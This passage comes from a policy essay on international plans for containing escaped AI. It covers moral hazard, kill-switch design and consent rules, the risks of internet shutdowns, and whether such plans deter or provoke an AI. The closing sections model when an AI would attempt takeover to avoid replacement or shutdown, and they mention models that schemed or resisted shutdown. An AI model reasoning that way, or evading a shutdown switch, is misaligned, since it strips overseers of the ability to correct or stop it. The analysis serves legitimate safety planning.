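The experiments most relevant to this objection concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed high in the atmosphere. Critics have long feared that people who hear about it will care less about cutting emissions. In an experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay for cuts in carbon emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering paid for more cuts than those who hadn't.

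In a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Support fell only slightly when the text presented it as a minor solution. In economic games that Talbot Andrews and colleagues reported in 2022, one player decided whether to use geoengineering and the others paid to prevent a simulated disaster. The others kept paying when geoengineering was in use, but the players making the decision expected them to stop and so avoided using it.

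Overall, these experiments provide only limited evidence of moral hazard. They suggest that governments should describe a playbook as a partial measure that might fail. But the participants were members of the public making small choices, not people running companies in a race with rivals and with billions of dollars at stake.

Governments could also discourage carelessness by charging a developer for the cost of any response its AI made necessary. The charge would have to depend on the escape, and increase if the developer reported it late. A penalty for triggering the playbook would give the developer in A a reason to keep quiet, much as travel bans gave governments a reason not to report outbreaks.

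### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make things worse even if nobody becomes careless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

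Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

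It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures. The argument doesn't cover ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilizing them doesn't make them more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as apparently sound reasoning with an implausible conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up a premise.

Optimists would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, while causing damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, they argue, random fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

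Others would look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is a similar case, because the loss of the village might have led people to protect the town.

The reply closest to a playbook is *mitigation*, which targets the second premise by reducing the damage when the failure comes, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as a ripple in a pond is easy to make and very hard to cancel. That shows only that mitigation may fail. Mitigation would do harm only if it delayed the failure until AI was more powerful, or made the timing less predictable, so that the extra damage from late failures outweighed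 the damage avoided in early ones. Cappelen and colleagues concede that ordinary mitigation can be valuable if it doesn't speed up development. They also accept that handles attached to the rock, which prevent some falls and slow others, might be a great idea even though the climber would go higher.

A playbook could cause the kind of delay critics worry about. Suppose it contains every weak agent that escapes, so that the first AI to kill 10,000 people is a very capable one. Without the playbook, a smaller disaster might have frightened governments into stopping AI development in time. Suppose the early disaster causes a loss of 10, and the later one has probability *q* and causes a loss of 100. If the early disaster would have led governments to prevent the later one with probability *r*, the playbook avoids a loss of 10 but adds an expected loss of 100 × *q* × *r*. It backfires if *q*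 × *r* is greater than 0.1. If the later disaster has a 20% chance of happening, the playbook backfires only if the early one would have been more than 50% likely to prevent it.

Even a disaster may not lead governments to agree on prevention. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments still disagree about how to prevent the next pandemic. Smaller incidents can also serve as warnings. The July intrusion at Hugging Face killed nobody, but Lieu and Moran cited it when they introduced their bill. A playbook that required governments to publish an account of every escape would provide much of the warning without the deaths. Aviation safety programs already record near misses for a similar reason.

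### Halting development first

Opponents of a playbook may also think that governments should work on prevention instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI proposal, would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit is lower than what companies had already used. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

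The researchers want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who might run it, not just the few companies able to train it. A containment playbook starts at this harder stage. Delay also makes prevention harder, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 243-fold in five years, and monitoring large data centers would eventually not be enough.

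They consider better defenses insufficient, since some attacks may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, AI could probably attack infrastructure before anyone had secured it. In the break-even condition, their view means that *e* is close to zero for a superintelligence. If most of the expected loss comes from superintelligence, a playbook would be worth very little, and diverting even a little effort from prevention could make it harmful. The conclusion is much weaker if many incidents involve less capable AIs that governments could contain.

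Nobody has measured how much effort a playbook would draw away from pursuing a halt. The two overlap, because both require officials to know where the chips are. The MIRI researchers say that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also want measures ready for alarmed leaders to adopt quickly, which is much like the argument for a playbook.

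Diplomatic attention is harder to share. If Washington and Beijing spend the next year agreeing on who answers an alert, they may regard that as their AI agreement and turn to other issues. Officials' time is also limited. Britain was slow to fix the problems that Exercise Cygnus had revealed partly because the government moved staff from pandemic planning to another contingency plan, for leaving the European Union without a deal.

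AI companies already devote some of their preparation to politics. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterward. OpenAI said its exercises don't treat such scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. This kind of preparation would help prevent or contain an escape only if the resulting laws did.

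### What planning can reveal

Supporters reply that prevention will sometimes fail, however much effort goes into it. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems more complex and faster. He focuses mainly on damage below the level of a global catastrophe, so his argument supports a playbook for moderate incidents better than one for superintelligence.

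Much of the work he recommends would help prevent incidents as well as contain them, including limiting what an agent can access, recording which agent took which action, and watching for unusual behavior. Suppose preparing a playbook led companies to do more of this work, cutting the chance of an incident from 2% to 1.9%. Even if the playbook reduced the loss from each incident by only 5%, the expected loss would fall by nearly 10%.

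Planning could also reveal problems that officials would otherwise discover during an emergency. Jackson points out that a data center operator may have trouble telling one customer's misbehaving AI from everyone else's activity, and could then have to disconnect the whole building. C's negotiators would learn this the first time they asked a cloud company to isolate a single customer in a drill, and they would then have to pay for a fix. But Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents too, which officials produce to show they have done something. The unfinished lessons of Exercise Cygnus suggest the same can happen after a rehearsal.

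A plan has more influence when something depends on whether it works. Clarke and Perrow cite the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, as an example of unrealistic planning, and argue that organizations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems. But the need for a workable evacuation plan also helped keep the plant from opening. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US regulators required workable emergency plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it couldn't evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in the planning, and the state government supported the county. The owners had spent billions of dollars on the plant, but it never operated commercially. Governments could apply a similar rule to AI by keeping the most capable agents out of any data center whose operator had failed to isolate them in a drill.

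## The objection that the means of shutdown create new dangers

Critics of shutdown powers argue that the equipment and authority meant to stop a rogue AI could cut off hospitals, look like an act of war, or push an AI into acting sooner. An intruder could also use the mechanism that data center staff use to cut off servers in a drill. Some of these dangers exist as soon as the equipment and authority do, even if no government ever uses them. Others arise only from misuse, and governments can reduce those with rules and practice. The arguments mostly come from debates about the AI Kill Switch Act, internet security and measures the United States might take alone, and not all of them apply to an international playbook.

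### Who could seize the switch

Six days after Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Bambauer and Nguyen argued against it in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They begin with the kind of scenario they think inspired the bill, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, attacks the electricity grid, and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch wouldn't fix this problem and would create new risks to infrastructure that the US economy depends on. They want regulators to concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Their scenario also suggests how a switch could backfire, since an AI that can change its servers' passwords might also get the credentials for the switch.

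Another opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls a mandatory switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers create on purpose and attackers will want to exploit. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, a command that stops a model could also stop the services that use it.

The article's precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. CyberScoop says a flaw found the next year let unauthorized parties exploit this access. But Matt Blaze, the cryptographer who discovered the flaw, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The equivalent for a kill switch would be an AI quietly disabling it, which is a good reason not to rely on the switch but isn't a new danger.

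The backdoor argument is also fairly weak against the Act itself. A company that runs its own model can already turn it off, and so can anyone who takes over its controls. If a government order arrives as a document that employees check and carry out, hackers gain little beyond the chance to forge one.

A switch inside the hardware would be more dangerous. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that data center chips could stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker could then shut the chips down just by blocking the message, and a damaged cable could shut them down by accident. Letting chips run for 24 hours without a message would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also delay a deliberate one by a day, enough time for four doublings in the earlier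 example.

Gruetzemacher's proposals have a similar weakness. Circuit breakers that disconnect by default when something tampers with them would help an attacker who wanted an outage. He also suggests that the most drastic shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody could reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. An attacker could trigger that shutdown by cutting their communications.

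Centralization increases the damage an attacker could do with a stolen key. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) examines two systems of digital signatures, one for domain names and one for routes between networks. The signatures prevent forgery, but a high-level key also gives its holder power over everything that depends on it. An attacker who stole one could make a whole group of websites unreachable for anyone who checks the signatures, and outsiders couldn't distinguish the change from a routine key replacement. Countries such as Egypt and Syria had already cut their own internet connections, and central keys could let a government cut another country's. The researchers assumed that every network used the signatures, which was far from true in 2017.

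#### Requiring several people to agree

The usual protection is to require several people's consent. If all the hardware that holds the domain name system's main key became inaccessible, five of seven designated people would have to cooperate to reconstruct the backup key. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a 2024 paper that similarly suggested requiring several outside regulators to approve certain AI training tasks. The paper compared this to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. It also proposed chips that would slow down or stop if a regulator didn't renew their digital license. According to Slashdot, the researchers warned that shutting chips down remotely had its own risks.

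Neither of these consent rules is for a shutdown, but the principle is the same. The earlier example, in which an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each person, can be extended to a five-of-seven rule:

| Rule for ordering a shutdown | AI can trigger a false one | AI can block a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three people must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any five of seven must agree | 0.02% | 2.6% |

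The five-of-seven rule does better than the three-person rule on both counts, because the AI would need to corrupt five people to start a shutdown and three to block one. But the figures again depend on the assumption of independence, and reaching five people takes longer than reaching one.

A simpler protection is to have no remote channel. Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." A playbook of consent agreements, contact lists and trained staff at each site would give hackers little to seize. Shutdown machinery is dangerous mainly when its switches are remote, central or automatic. Governments could automate only mild measures that expire on their own, such as a freeze on new cloud accounts, and have people do any physical disconnection.

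#### The rightful owner of the switch

People with legitimate control of a shutdown switch may also misuse it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is still dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who serves in an administration that had barred Anthropic from federal work and called it "radical left". The Next Web reports that critics fear the power could also serve as a political weapon. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down foreign fears of a US "kill switch".

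An international playbook could address Klaassen and Frazier's questions better than a national law, at least for people outside the United States. If C's own officials carry out every measure in C, under conditions C has agreed to, Washington has no shutdown power there to misuse. C's government could still use the playbook as a pretext for disconnecting an opposition newspaper, so the agreement should limit which servers officials can isolate and require them to explain their actions publicly afterward.

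### When containment looks like an attack

Some measures could start a war even if everyone who ordered them acted in good faith. The extreme case is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, created by exploding nuclear warheads above other countries. Vermeer writes that without multilateral communication and credible signals of intent, this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Nuclear-armed adversaries or partners might respond in kind.

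Notifying other governments first would be of limited help, because they might not believe the notice. A country planning a real first strike would have good reason to claim that it was only fighting an AI, and the AI might send false announcements. Even an honest warning may not reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia and other countries before launching a rocket to study the northern lights. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. A single unarmed rocket caused this alarm in peacetime. Because warnings can fail in these ways, a playbook should leave the pulse out altogether.

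Less violent measures can also look hostile. Armed forces use the internet, as do financial, traffic control and public safety services. If country A disabled undersea cables that country C's forces relied on, C might think an attack had begun. A hunter/killer AI would need advanced offensive hacking abilities to get into the servers running the rogue AI. C's security staff would see two hostile programs and might reasonably try to remove both.

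Notification is much more useful when each government acts on its own territory. If C isolates its own data center, D mainly needs to know that C did it deliberately and that no one is attacking D's services there. C could send a short message with a prearranged code as it acts, without waiting for a reply. The Norwegian case suggests sending it directly to D's military duty officers as well as to the ministry that handles AI. The message might alert the AI, but the AI would probably notice anyway that the data center had been cut off.

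Most of this danger therefore comes from acting across a border or without warning, and a playbook could reduce it. But preparing to act without C's consent would be dangerous from the start. If A secretly planted tools in C's networks so that it could shut the networks down in an emergency, C might find the tools before any emergency arose and would have no good reason to believe they were meant for a rogue AI.

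### Disabling the defenders

Containment measures may also hurt the people fighting the AI. Vermeer says an electromagnetic pulse should be used only if it would damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it would damage people's ability to keep responding. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover while its opponents were still without computers, telephones and electricity.

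An internet shutdown also helps only if it slows the AI more than it slows the response. Suppose governments would need 24 hours to act with the networks running, and the number of installations doubles every six hours. Starting from one installation, they would face 16 by the time they acted. If a partial shutdown lengthened the doubling time to 12 hours but tripled the response time to 72 hours, because officials could no longer reach each other or search for copies remotely, they would face 64. Disconnecting hindered the response to the Morris worm in a similar way, because people at the disconnected sites couldn't get the fixes.

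Reconnecting can take days too. Rothenberger and colleagues found that replacing a compromised root key for the domain name system could take up to 48 hours, and longer on machines that needed manual updates. They also point out that the attacker may have disabled the email, support forums and payment companies needed for the recovery. A playbook should therefore include a rehearsed procedure for switching everything back on without those services.

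For people outside the response teams, the harm would grow with each day of a shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for several days would cause severe supply shortages, and that losing power would endanger patients on life support. Cold countries could be especially vulnerable if their natural gas were cut off in winter. He lists the things an AI needs roughly by how much shutting them down would harm people, from least to most: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. That is a reasonable default order for a playbook, although responders might have to skip steps if the AI had already spread.

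Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, offer a more precise rule. Officials should look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. They might block one network address or many, or disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data center. The rule works best against a known account on a known machine. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that an agent that escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require broader measures and more coordination.

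Narrow measures also have to exist before the emergency. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed why, since it was aimed at foreign users but reached far beyond them. In this respect, having more tools makes careless use less dangerous, because officials with a precise tool don't have to choose between a blunt one and doing nothing.

Even a precise measure can go wrong, so essential services should be able to survive one. To prepare for C's pre-authorized twelve hours, a hospital might keep patient records on a local machine and practice working without its AI agents. Participants in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues also prioritized the resilience of critical infrastructure. Hardening essential services is probably the best of these replies because it also protects against ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts, and gives an attacker no new switch to seize. But governments have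 been slow to do it. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

### Deterring an AI or provoking it

A shutdown plan could also be dangerous because an AI believes the plan will work. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures would deter an AI from trying to take control, since it would be less sure of succeeding. But Gruetzemacher also warns that systems that know they will soon be replaced "may take significant risks".

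Both claims can be true, depending on what the AI expects to happen if it behaves. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continued ordinary use at 10, and shutdown at zero. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 10%. A playbook that cut the chance from 15% to 5% would deter it. But if the AI expected its developer to replace it next month anyway, it would gain almost nothing by behaving, so it would attempt a takeover even with a 5% chance of success.

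Announcing the playbook too early could make matters worse. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and ordinary use 10. The AI has a 15% chance of success now and expects a 40% chance in two years, so it waits. Governments then announce measures that will reduce its chance to 5% when they take effect next year. Waiting is now worth only 10, while acting immediately is still worth 15, so the AI acts.

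People might still be better off, because a takeover attempt with a 15% chance of success is much less dangerous than one with a 40% chance, and a failed attempt would alert governments. But people would also lose two years in which researchers might have discovered the problem or the developer might have retired the AI without resistance.

Nobody knows whether a future AI would make this sort of calculation. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models schemed or resisted shutdown, but these don't show how a model would respond to a credible international plan. An AI might not care about its own survival, or might overestimate its chances and ignore the threat. The evidence is too weak to count deterrence as a benefit of a playbook or to treat provocation as a strong reason to reject one.

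Unlike the risk of a mistaken shutdown, the risk of provocation exists even if governments never use the plan. Keeping the plan secret would reduce this risk but would also remove any deterrent effect. A better approach is to leave the AI something to lose by escalating. If a minor breach led to a brief isolation and only an escape led to a full shutdown, an AI that had committed the lesser offense would still have a reason to stop there. Preserving its weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, might also make shutdown seem less final, although stored weights would need careful guarding. Governments could avoid the dangerous year in the example by putting the measures in place before announcing them, but the work would be hard to keep secret if legislatures had to approve the money.
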